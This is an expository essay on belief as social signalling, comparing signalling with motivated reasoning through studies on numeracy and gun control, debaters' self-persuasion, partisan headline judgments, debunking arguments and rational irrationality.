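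The idea that groupish belief is largely voluntary also fits badly with people who lose their faith against their will. The evangelical in Alexander's essay wants to keep believing for the sake of her friends and her church, and she would have no dilemma if she could decide to. Van Leeuwen could answer that she can still choose to belong and to profess the creed, and that only her mundane belief has gone. But then it's hard to say how what she has left differs from mere profession. Van Leeuwen presents the theory as a hypothesis for further research and doesn't claim to have refuted the single-attitude view.

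### Two ways of thinking about other people's beliefs

Westra (2023), in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, considers the question from the observer's point of view. He compares Sally, a character in a well-known psychological test for children, with George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Sally leaves a marble in her basket. Somebody moves it to a box while she is out, so she wrongly believes it is still in the basket. After Joe Biden had taken office, George told a television interviewer that Trump was still running the government and flying on Air Force One.

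In the false-belief test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and does not see it being moved to a box, so we expect her to look in the basket. If she went straight to the box, we would conclude that we had been wrong about what she believed. George says that Biden was not president. If he admitted that Biden was, his friends would probably accuse him of disloyalty, an accusation nobody would make against Sally for looking in the box.

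Westra concludes that people use two concepts of belief. They use an epistemic concept to track what others think is true, mainly to predict what they will do, and a symbolic concept to track the positions others take and hold them to those positions.

English speakers roughly mark the difference with "think" and "believe". In one experiment that Westra describes, participants completed a sentence about a man who held that aspirin was not a cure. They were much more likely to write "believes" if his reason was that prayer works better, and "thinks" if his reason was that aspirin had failed before. Speakers of Fante, Thai, Mandarin and Bislama tend to make a similar distinction. Children as young as five are more willing to say that two people can both be right when they disagree about whether God performs miracles than when they disagree about the size of germs, and adults are even more willing.

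This evidence concerns how people talk and think about belief, so there may still be only one kind of belief. Westra takes no position on whether there is more than one. He points out that both sides accept that some beliefs yield to evidence and others resist it, so observers would find two concepts useful either way. Mandelbaum and his colleagues, for example, think all beliefs are the same kind of state, but say the mind stores them in separate fragments and protects the ones that matter to a person's identity.

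Westra distinguishes how confident people are in a belief from how much they care about it, which answers the possible objection that "believe" only means "think strongly". He is highly confident that Toronto is in Canada but doesn't care about it. People often care a great deal about a controversial belief while their confidence in it rises and falls from one survey to the next. When a poll reports that millions of people "believe" something, the respondents may therefore be telling the pollster where they stand, while the pollster may be recording their answers as what they expect to be true.

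### Believing without acting

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers another account of why people hold startling beliefs and carry on as before. According to Westra, Mercier thinks such beliefs are cut off from the everyday ones that people reason with when deciding what to do. Like Williams, Mercier and his colleague Sacha Altay use Pizzagate as their example. One man took an assault rifle to the restaurant to free the children he believed were in the basement, but hardly anyone else did more than share the story or post a bad review.

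Anthropologists have noticed the same thing in religion. Tania Luhrmann observes that people talk as if their gods were straightforwardly real but don't act that way, and that they have to work to keep the gods feeling real. Scott Atran points out that the Itza' Maya speak of sorcerers who turn into animals, yet eat pork without worrying that they might be eating a person.

Inaction is weaker evidence of disbelief than it first appears. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of young children every year, and most people who know this do nothing about it, yet nobody suggests that they don't believe it. Many people who accepted Pizzagate lived far from Washington, and they thought that powerful politicians were protecting the criminals, so they had reason to think calling the police would be useless. Someone who holds that all beliefs are of one kind can explain much of their inaction by what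 they believed and how hard it would have been to act on it.

That explanation also has limits. People who sincerely thought that children were being tortured in a known building would surely do more than write a negative restaurant review, even if they distrusted the police. The review, like the wrong answer about the photograph, seems to be an easy way to join in.

People have acted on their beliefs about vaccines and elections. Refusing a vaccine is easy, and millions did it. In January 2021, a crowd who said the presidential election was fraudulent broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result. Some may have come to be with other people, but many went to prison for acting as if the claim were true. Even if Mercier is right that some beliefs don't guide action, people can start to act on them, and they seem most likely to do so when their group gives them something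 definite to do.

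## How signalling differs from motivated reasoning

Signalling theory explains why a person might want to hold a belief, for example to please her friends, but it doesn't explain how she comes to hold it, since she can't believe something simply by deciding to. Psychologists usually explain that step by motivated reasoning, which means gathering and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. The two ideas are compatible, but they are easy to mistake for rivals because they share most of their political examples.

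### Reaching the conclusion one wants

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the correct answer, whatever it is, and reason in the way they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and rely on the memories and rules most likely to produce it.

For example, a student who wants to think she will succeed at university may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and may work out a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she could perhaps have argued the opposite equally well. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier researchers.

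Kunda also argued that people try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. A student who has failed every exam will probably have to admit that she is in trouble. Motivated reasoning should therefore distort beliefs most when the evidence is mixed.

This limit is a problem for Williams's hypothesis about absurd beliefs, because a more ridiculous claim is better at cutting believers off from other groups but harder for a member to justify to herself. In his Cardiff University essay, Williams says that communities of believers reward people who justify the community's preferred beliefs and shun those who challenge them. A new flat-earther doesn't have to work out why ships disappear over the horizon, because other members have already made videos about it. If a group has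 no such arguments, Kunda's account implies that its members will more often profess the claim than believe it.

### Protecting an identity

Identity-protective cognition, a term associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's beliefs in line with one's group. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) describe it as a psychological defence that steers people away from beliefs that could alienate those they depend on.

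Their explanation is close to Hanson's. Being wrong about climate change does an ordinary citizen no harm, but she may lose her friends' trust, and perhaps her job, if she rejects the view they expect her to hold.

Kahan and colleagues stress that few facts become symbols of group loyalty. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on such subjects most people end up agreeing with the best evidence. Once a fact does become a symbol, each person acts sensibly by siding with her group, but if everyone does this, the country is slower to recognise shared dangers.

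### What a belief is for and how it comes about

Signalling explains what a belief is for, while motivated reasoning explains how a person arrives at it. Both explanations can apply to the same belief. For example, someone may hold a belief because it reassures her friends, and have reached it by reading only the articles that support it.

Williams connects the two ideas in *Socially adaptive belief* (2021). He argues that people form some beliefs based on unconscious expectations about how others will react, and that others often reward ungrounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. He thinks this helps to explain identity-protective cognition, people's inflated opinions of themselves, and their habit of inventing respectable reasons for their actions. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, Williams (2023) adds that one reason researchers have struggled to agree on whether party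 loyalty biases reasoning is that they lack a good theory of why attachment to a group would motivate belief. An account of what beliefs do for people socially could fill that gap.

The difference also affects what might change such beliefs. If people deceive themselves to escape a painful reality, Williams writes, ending the deception is up to each individual, and we shouldn't expect many to succeed. If they are responding to social rewards, a group could change their beliefs by rewarding something else.

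Motivated reasoning and signalling can also occur separately. A father reading his daughter's test results may overrate her chances of recovery because he can't bear the alternative, even if he never tells anyone what he thinks. A woman who marries into a devout family may take up its creed because the family welcomes her for it, repeating the words every week until they seem true without ever weighing the evidence.

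These two cases lead to different predictions:

| What happens | The convert's belief (signalling only) | The father's belief (motivated reasoning only) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An audience that likes the belief is watching | Gets stronger | Hardly changes |
| Being wrong becomes more costly to the believer | Gets weaker once the cost exceeds the social reward | May get weaker through careful thought, or stronger because the wish is stronger |
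| The group changes its view | Changes too, even without new reasons | Stays the same unless the group has new evidence |
| Outsiders adopt the belief | Loses its value, so she may drop or exaggerate it | Stays the same, or gets stronger because more people agree |
| Does the believer process evidence? | Not necessarily | Yes, because he needs a justification |

Identity-protective cognition should look like signalling in the first four rows and like motivated reasoning in the last. A person protecting her identity cares how her group will react, but she also has to find arguments that she herself finds convincing.

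The first row is harder to test than it looks, because an audience can also make people more accurate. Kunda describes experiments in which participants who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. These participants had no reason to prefer one answer over another, so the best way to satisfy the audience was to be right. In some of the experiments, telling participants they would have to justify themselves had no effect if they had already seen the information. This suggests that participants who were told earlier took in the information more carefully, rather than adjusting their answers to look good. An audience's effect on a belief therefore depends on what people expect the audience to reward. Jordan and Rand's work on outrage also suggests that people may respond to an audience that isn't there, so a belief that people still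 hold in private could be a signal.

The fourth row shows the clearest difference between the two explanations. Students stopped wearing their wristbands when the campus geeks started wearing them, but a father who thinks his daughter will recover has no reason to change his mind when a stranger agrees.

### Four explanations of one belief

Suppose Nora lives in a town with a paper mill and believes the mill doesn't pollute the river. A campaign group has tested the water and says it is polluted, while the mill's chemist says it is clean.

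Nora's belief that the river is clean might be a signal. Most of her neighbours work at the mill, and people who complain about the river are usually newcomers who would be happy to see the mill close. Her belief shows that she is on the town's side.

A mother's belief that a river is safe to swim in might come from motivated reasoning, even if she has no audience for it. Her children have swum there every summer, and she doesn't want to think that she has harmed them. She looks for mistakes in a report by campaigners and for reassurance in a report by a chemist.

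Or she might trust the chemist more. Suppose she starts with even odds that the river is polluted, thinks the chemist is right 90% of the time and the campaigners 60%, and assumes their errors are independent. The campaigners' report multiplies the odds of pollution by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the chemist's multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The odds fall from 1 to about 0.17, a probability of 14%. Her cousin in the city, who thinks the campaigners are right 90% of the time and the chemist 60%, would reach 86% from the same two reports, so they can disagree without either of them wanting a particular answer.

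The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a fourth explanation, that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Liars may look nervous or contradict themselves, which is less likely if they believe what they say. If Nora is trying to sell a house by the river, she will convince buyers more easily by believing that the water is clean. This differs from signalling because Nora's belief helps her persuade buyers of something about the river, rather than showing her neighbours something about her.

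We could distinguish these explanations by seeing what changes her mind:

| Explanation | What should weaken her belief |
| --- | --- |
| Signalling | She moves to a city where nobody cares about the mill |
| Motivated reasoning | She learns that the chemicals in question can't hurt swimmers |
| Trust in the chemist | The chemist admits to inventing results |
| Persuading others | She sells the house |

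The news about swimmers removes Nora's reason for wanting the river to be clean, but gives her no evidence that it is polluted. If she then accepts the campaigners' report, her earlier doubts probably came from that wish. Several of the explanations may be true at once. For example, Nora may trust the chemist partly because he is a neighbour, in which case her loyalty affects her belief by influencing whom she trusts.

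There is some evidence that people follow their party partly because they trust it. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which a party's position influenced people less when they also had information about the policy. Making people think harder did not reduce the party's influence. A voter who knows nothing else about a bill can reasonably treat her party's support as a hint about it, and she needs the hint less once she knows what the bill does. This effect of policy information would be harder to explain if voters followed their party only to show loyalty.

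### A table about gun control

The best-known experiment on identity-protective cognition tests whether people who are good with numbers use their skill to protect their politics. Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what they meant. In one version, the study compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not:

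| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75 of 298 cities with a ban (25%) and in 21 of 128 cities without one (16%), so cities with a ban did better. Most people instead notice that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban, which is much bigger than 75, or than the 107 cities without a ban where it rose, and conclude that the ban goes with more crime. They should compare proportions, because more cities had a ban. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer, and others saw them as the results of a skin cream trial.

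Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. Among those in the top tenth for numeracy, 75% got the skin-cream version right, but only 57% got the gun-ban version right. Kahan and colleagues estimated that, on the gun-ban version, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it fitted their politics than if it conflicted. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points.

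They argue that numerate people did the difficult calculation only when the quick answer was unwelcome. A numerate supporter of gun control who glances at the table above sees bad news for her side, does the calculation, and finds that her first reading was wrong, while a numerate opponent sees good news and stops there. If this is right, teaching people more mathematics would make them disagree more about politically charged evidence.

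Other researchers have mostly failed to find the effect of numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. In one of the failures, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration. In another, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic subjects. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, so even the basic effect of politics was missing.

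Kahan and Peters had objected that the samples in earlier failed replications were too small and didn't represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues used a high-quality national sample of 2,355 people, which one of the original researchers agreed was representative enough. They kept the original numbers and asked about gun control and four other divisive subjects. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numerate people did better whether or not they liked the answer, and the political gap was no wider among them. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 among the more numerate half, though that difference could be due to chance.

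The claim that skill with numbers increases bias therefore looks doubtful, though the largest test still found a smaller effect of politics. That effect may also depend on how difficult the problem is. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, found that people's bias dropped significantly when they saw a simplified version of a numerical problem. Kunda's limit would explain this, since a wrong answer is harder to justify when the right one is obvious.

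Some of the remaining effect may come from what people report rather than how they read the table. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, repeated the gun-control problem and offered some participants a small payment for the correct answer. They made the offer after the table had disappeared, so it couldn't affect how anyone read it. The payment reduced the bias, which means that without it, some people gave the answer they liked even though they had understood the unwelcome result or could at least have made a fairer guess. But people paid to report an unwelcome result also became more sceptical of the study behind it. Khanna and Sood suggest that reducing the bias in people's answers caused it to reappear in their judgement of the study.

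### Honest people who disagree

Even if everyone in these experiments answered sincerely, the results might not show motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that the most common designs change more than people's motives. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. But people usually already believe the conclusions they like and consider the parties they like reliable. Even an unbiased person would take prior beliefs and the reliability of a source into account.

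Suppose two honest readers think that a study is equally likely to be sound, in which case it gives the right answer, or worthless, in which case its answer is a coin toss. One of them is 80% sure that gun bans reduce crime, and the other thinks the chance is 20%. They then learn that the study found that bans reduce crime:

| | Reader who began at 80% | Reader who began at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
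| Chance that the study is sound, after seeing the result | 62% | 29% |
| Chance that bans reduce crime, after seeing the result | 92% | 43% |

The sceptic thinks much less of the study than the believer does, and their judgments would have been reversed if the result had gone the other way. Both readers followed the rules of probability and moved towards the study's finding, though an experimenter could easily mistake this pattern for bias. They are right to judge the study partly by how plausible its result is, just as someone would be right to doubt a thermometer that shows 60 degrees in the kitchen.

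The objection applies less directly to Kahan's experiment, which asked participants what the table showed, not whether it was true. Prior beliefs could still affect the answers, because people sensibly check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. When Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants about their prior beliefs and controlled for them, the effect of politics fell only from 9 points to 8. This is good evidence that something besides prior beliefs affected the answers, though a few survey questions can't capture everything a person thinks about a subject. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) questions whether the experiment would support identity protection even if its results were secure.

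Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s raised much the same objection to all the research on motivated reasoning. They argued that people might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible, not because they wanted to reach them.

To isolate the effect of motives, researchers have to change what people want without changing their evidence or prior beliefs. They can randomly choose who gets paid for accuracy, or randomly give some people a reason to prefer one side.

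### Paying for accuracy or popularity

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) report four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether 16 political headlines were accurate. Eight headlines were true and eight were false, and in each set four appealed more to Democrats and four to Republicans. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for judging the headlines correctly.

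Payment reduced the partisan divide in belief by about 30%. Nearly all of the change came from people accepting more true headlines that favoured the other party. In the first experiment, they accepted 38% of these without payment and 52% with it. Payment made no clear difference to how many false headlines people accepted, including those that favoured their own party. If many participants had known that those headlines were false and endorsed them out of loyalty, payment should have reduced the number they accepted.

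The second experiment, with 998 people, also tested a social motive. Some participants earned money for correctly guessing which headlines members of their own party would like if they shared them on social media, and others earned money both for this and for accuracy. The score in the table is the number of true headlines a person accepted minus the number of false ones:

| What participants earned money for | Average score |
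| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.02 |
| Accuracy | 3.01 |
| Guessing what their party would like | 1.78 |
| Both | 2.42 |

Across all four groups, guessing what one's party would like significantly reduced accuracy. Most of the reduction occurred among people who were also paid for accuracy. Among those who weren't, accuracy fell from 2.02 to 1.78, which could be due to chance.

The guessing task made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but it didn't make them favour their own side's headlines more when judging what was true. It did make them more willing to share news that suited their side. This is a mixed result for signalling theory, since thinking about what allies would like affected what people wanted to say in public more clearly than what they believed. However, a few minutes of guessing is a weak substitute for years among friends with strong opinions, and nobody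 in the experiment was going to see the answers and approve of them.

People paid for accuracy might answer by guessing what fact-checkers think. In their fourth experiment, Rathje and colleagues therefore asked some participants to be accurate without paying them. These participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content harms one's reputation, and they expected to find out how well they had done. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that favoured the other party, compared with 35% for people given no encouragement and 49% for those who were paid. Because the text appealed to reputation, part of the improvement may have been a response to a social reward, but the experiment didn't test this separately from the request to be accurate or the promise of feedback.

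These experiments show that motives affect what people report about the news, so prior beliefs alone can't explain their answers. They don't show which motive the payment overcame. It would have given people a reason to answer more carefully whether they wanted to please their party, wanted the headline to be false or hadn't bothered to think.

### Arguing for a side drawn by lot

Competitive debaters often have to defend opinions they don't hold, because the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) used this random assignment to test whether having to persuade others changes what people believe. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two of them online, with 19 motions in total.

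Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and filled in a questionnaire just before they spoke. It asked them to estimate the probability that factual claims helpful to one side were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for instance, they judged whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the passport-free Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

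Before the sides were drawn, the two groups of debaters had the same average beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, those who had to defend the motion thought facts that favoured it were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than those who had to oppose it did. Debaters also became about 6 points more confident that teams on their side would win the same debate in other rooms. Before the debate, they were not clearly more generous to a charity connected with their side. On two of these three measures, the assigned side had a larger effect than the debaters' own politics.

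Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour changed little. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Debaters did become able to list more arguments for their opponents' side. Experienced and successful debaters changed their factual beliefs less, but their confidence in their side was just as biased. All these effects were about a fifth of the average size found in earlier laboratory studies.

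At the online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from 5 to 50 euros for some debaters and found no clear effect. This result is weaker evidence than the tenfold increase suggests, because the prize rule hardly penalised small errors. Even if the organisers picked that answer for payment, a debater whose estimate was 7 points from her honest one would lose only about 2.5 cents on average with the small prize and 25 cents with the large one.

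Prior beliefs can't explain the difference between the two sides, because a lottery decided which side each debater argued. Signalling loyalty can't explain it either, since everyone in the room knew that a debater's position revealed nothing about her real allegiances. Trivers's explanation fits better, because the debaters had a strong reason to be persuasive. His theory also requires that believing one's own case makes one more convincing, and judges did give higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side. But someone who already agrees with a position has probably heard more arguments for it, which could explain the higher scores.

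Another, simpler explanation for how the debaters persuaded themselves is that they spent 15 minutes looking mainly for arguments on one side. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this accounted for part of the effect. A debater who finds six good arguments for her side may forget that she barely looked for any on the other. In that case, her new belief is a by-product of preparing and needn't exist to make her more convincing. Researchers could test this by asking some debaters to prepare a case for a teammate to deliver. If one-sided preparation is the whole cause, they should come to believe the case as much as the person who has to argue for it.

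## What a signalling origin implies about accuracy

The debaters who came to believe the side they had drawn by lot had little reason to trust their new beliefs, since a different draw would have led them to believe the opposite. The same worry applies to someone who believes what her friends reward her for believing, because different friends would have rewarded something else. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining where it came from.

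### The debunking argument

For beliefs that work as signals, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person holds a belief because of its effect on the people around her.
2. The belief would have the same effect on them if it were false.
3. So she would hold it whether or not it was true.
4. **So** the fact that she holds it is no evidence that it is true.

A signalling origin doesn't show that a belief is false. A man who bets on horses by the colour of the jockeys' shirts sometimes picks the winner. Any independent evidence for the belief still counts as much as it did before, but the believer can't treat her own conviction, or her friends' conviction, as further evidence.

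In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi applies the argument to the moral, political and religious assumptions that bind a community together. He doesn't object to beliefs acquired by chance. Someone who picks up a history book while waiting for a late friend can trust what she learns about a medieval city if the book is reliable, even though she would have learned nothing if her friend had been on time. A belief tracks the truth if the person would be less likely to hold it if it were false, and a belief that depends only on social rewards fails this test.

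Joshi thinks that a person who believes what her group rewards was never justified in that belief, because she has been using an unreliable method all along. Learning about the psychology only helps her notice this. He contrasts her with someone who sees a sheet of paper that looks red and later learns that a red lamp lights the room. That person was justified until she learned about the lamp.

People are bad at seeing their own biases, so Joshi offers three conditions that suggest bias is likely. The conditions are that being wrong does the believer almost no harm, her community watches what she believes, and the evidence is too complicated for anyone to check the answer easily. He compares these conditions to a pilot's altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs a pilot's judgment without his noticing, so above a certain height he should rely on set procedures rather than on how things seem to him.

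The first two conditions come from Hanson, and the third is similar to Kunda's point that people need some justification for what they want to believe. People will accept a correction if they think Theresa May was prime minister in 2000, but if they prefer the worse of two economic policies, they can always find some argument for it.

Joshi considers an awkward case, the belief that humans built the pyramids. A person would lose respect for denying it, would not be harmed by being wrong about it, and can't easily check it. He replies that nobody treats the pyramids as a test of loyalty, and that the scholars who study them face no pressure to reach a particular answer. The second reply seems better, because most people take their views about ancient Egypt from experts, so the experts' incentives to be accurate matter more than the public's.

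He also says that the argument doesn't apply to a contrarian who rejects whatever his group believes, although the contrarian may be wrong for other reasons. That seems too generous, because a contrarian may want to look like an independent thinker, as Hanson's UFO example suggests, and then his beliefs depend on an audience too.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is a claim about motives, and other explanations often fit just as well. *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to Caplan, describes a conference of economists who agreed that foreign aid does harm. To explain why rich countries still give it, they suggested various unsavoury motives, including the pleasure of favouring aid. The reply raises a simpler possibility, that people who support a bad policy may not know it is bad.

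People may also follow their group because they want to be right. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people trust members of their own party because they infer that those members are more likely to be correct. Joshi discusses a similar defence by Levy in a later essay, *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*. Native American communities prepared corn with an alkali, which releases niacin and prevents the disease pellagra. When asked why, they usually said it was the custom. They were right to follow it, though nobody could have explained the chemistry.

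Whether conformity works this well depends on how the group formed its beliefs. A community that left out the alkali got ill, whereas a party can be wrong about the causes of crime for decades without its members suffering for it. Joshi imagines a man who believes everything a highly reliable oracle tells him. His beliefs track the truth, however biased he is towards the oracle. But if several people claim to be oracles and he chooses one because he likes the architecture of her temple, he has no reason to think she is reliable.

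An example in Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* supports the second premise. A man alone on a desert island can safely hold almost any view of history. Once another castaway arrives, the man may lose some respect if his view is odd. Caplan writes that the danger is "deviance, not error", because the man would lose respect just as easily by holding sensible views among people with bizarre ones.

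The premise fails when the audience can check the answer and cares about it. A weather forecaster who wants to impress her colleagues has to say what she really expects, because they will see tomorrow's weather. Her forecast signals her ability and is also good evidence about the weather.

Social rewards can also mislead someone who isn't seeking them. Joshi describes a woman who takes ten marbles from the top of an urn of red and blue ones. Eight are blue, so she concludes that most of the marbles in the urn are blue. Then she learns that somebody put iron in the red ones and shook the urn, which would have made them sink. The eight marbles really are blue, but she can no longer infer much about the rest from them. Similarly, if members of a group keep quiet about evidence against its creed, a newcomer can weigh everything she hears fairly and still end up believing the creed.

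### What an observer can learn from a profession

Suppose an observer thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and then hears a member of some group profess it. By Bayes' rule, he should compare how likely the member was to profess it if it were true with how likely she was to profess it if it were false. Because he started at 50%, the new probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

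| Chance of professing if true | Chance of professing if false | Calculation | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 / 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.25 |

The first row shows the debunking argument in its pure form. Members profess the claim as often when it is false as when it is true, so an observer learns nothing about whether it is true, however many members profess it.

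The second row is probably more typical. Members like the claim, but some would give it up if it were false. If ten members had judged it independently and all professed it, the probability that it is true would rise to about 98%, but it would stay at 60% if nine were copying the tenth.

The observer learns more here from a member's refusal to profess the claim than from a member professing it. A member has a 10% chance of refusing if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, so one refusal lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 20%. If three members independently professed the claim and one refused, the probability would be about 46%. This assumes the member who refuses isn't trying to impress somebody else.

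The third row represents a group that prizes absurdity, as in Williams's hypothesis, so a member's professing a claim is evidence against it. But such a group can favour false claims only by relying on some sign that they are false, and the obvious sign is that outsiders find them ridiculous. An observer who has already taken the outsiders' reasons into account shouldn't lower his estimate of the claim's probability again because the group likes it.

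The result also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. If good evidence had already made a claim 95% likely, someone professing belief in it would leave it at 95% in the first row's case. If a claim began at 1%, as a story about a secret crime in a pizzeria might, someone professing belief in it would raise it only to about 1.5% in the second row's case.

### Agreeing with one party about everything

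Another of Joshi's arguments doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, he points out that Americans' opinions on apparently unrelated questions are correlated. He cites a survey of 406 people on nine issues, including abortion, guns, carbon taxes and policing. Their answers on each issue correlated with their general politics at between 0.48 and 0.58, ignoring the sign. Support for a higher minimum wage had a correlation of 0.44 with the view that police unfairly target African Americans. For comparison, the correlation between the height and weight of male students is about 0.4.

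If a loyal partisan is right about all nine issues, her opposite in the other party is wrong about all nine. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain that, because someone guessing the answers to nine yes-or-no questions has only a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong. The partisan therefore needs to explain what leads her opponents to the wrong answer on so many unrelated subjects. Joshi thinks it is more likely that neither side is right about everything and that something other than the truth produced both sets of opinions.

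One mistake can lead to many others when questions are connected. An engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every calculation about the landing wrong. Joshi therefore exempts from his argument libertarians, Marxists and others whose opinions follow from one principle. He also considers whether a difference in moral intuitions could explain the party divide. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that conservatives respond more than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives could be wrong about many subjects at once if those intuitions mislead people, and liberals could be if the intuitions are a good guide. Joshi calls this the most promising reply but doubts that Haidt's questionnaire measures the intuitions fairly, because its questions about sanctity mention chastity but not, for instance, the environment.

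The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *The Rational Partisan* that belonging to a cluster of opinion can be a sign of being right. Suppose people think independently about nine unrelated questions, and each has a 60% chance of getting any one right. Only about 1% will get all nine right, but no other set of answers will be as common. A set that is wrong only about abortion, for example, will turn up about 0.7% of the time. Independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, while other clusters consist of people copying a leader. If there are two clusters and one of them formed around the truth, a person at the centre of either has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, instead of 1%.

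However, her confidence on each question that divides the two clusters should fall from 60% to about 50%, unless she has evidence that favours her side, such as a good argument about the minimum wage itself. Hedden's model therefore supports much of Joshi's advice that partisans should be less sure of the opinions that divide them from the other party.

The hopeful part of Hedden's result also depends on which clusters a person is looking at. In a population of a million where half think independently and the other half copy one of two leaders, each leader would have about 250,000 followers and the cluster around the truth about 5,000 members. Someone there who agrees with a quarter of the population about everything is probably in a leader's cluster. Hedden accepts that the cluster around the truth may be small and needn't be either of the main parties.

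### When an error is cheap

A person gains by holding a belief that marks her identity when

*social benefit > cost of error × chance that acting on the belief matters.*

Suppose that each of three false beliefs would earn her goodwill worth $50:

| False belief | Cost of error | Chance that acting on it matters | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worse candidate would make a better president | $20,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 cents |
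| A useless remedy cures a rare disease | $1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 |
| A house by the river will never flood | $200,000 | 1 in 100 | $2,000 |

She gains by holding the first two beliefs and loses by holding the third. The false belief about the remedy could do the most harm of the three, but she still gains by holding it because she will probably never get the disease.

A mistaken vote is the standard example of an error that does little harm to the person who makes it. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, a set of encyclopedia entries, Caplan imagines a voter who could spend an hour finding out which candidate's policies would be worth $100 more to him. If his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, that hour is worth a thousandth of a cent. Economists call it rational ignorance when people don't learn something because knowing it would benefit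 them so little.

Ignorance doesn't explain why people are so certain about politics and religion, or why their mistakes lean in one direction. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, proposed that people enjoy some beliefs more than others and indulge in them when doing so does them little harm, which he calls rational irrationality. Unlike a rationally ignorant person, who gets tired of looking for the truth, a rationally irrational person avoids it. The Future of Freedom Foundation's review of *The Myth of the Rational Voter* gives the example of an employer who despises immigrants. He may well change his mind when competitors who hire immigrants start to beat him, because his prejudice is losing him money. As a voter, he can keep the same prejudice without losing any money.

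Caplan's theory covers more than signalling, because a belief can comfort or flatter someone even without an audience. But signalling may help answer an objection by the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the blog post *Myth of the Rational Academic*. Cowen asks why voters aren't far more irrational if being irrational does them no harm. Many people believe in astrology, for example, but few demand that their leaders use it. If social rewards maintain many political errors, we would expect voters to make only the errors that their friends reward, and most people's friends would find it ridiculous to govern by astrology.

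An error can do a lot of harm even if it doesn't hurt the person who holds it. Caplan compares this to driving a car whose fumes do a tenth of a cent's worth of harm to each of a million people. The total harm is $1,000, but the driver bears only a tenth of a cent of it.

Errors do less harm in an election if they are random. Suppose 10% of voters are well informed and the rest toss a coin. Each candidate gets about 45% from the coin-tossers, so the informed voters decide the result. Errors that signal group membership aren't random, but they could cancel out if two equally large groups made opposite errors. If one group had 52% of the voters and the other 38%, the larger group would decide the result however the informed voters voted.

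### When an error is expensive

The inequality predicts that people will avoid marker beliefs that are dangerous to act on. In *Evidence for epistemic cronyism*, Simler gives the example of an employee who has to stay friendly with a rival who keeps undermining him behind his back. The employee is safer smiling at the rival than believing the rival is nice.

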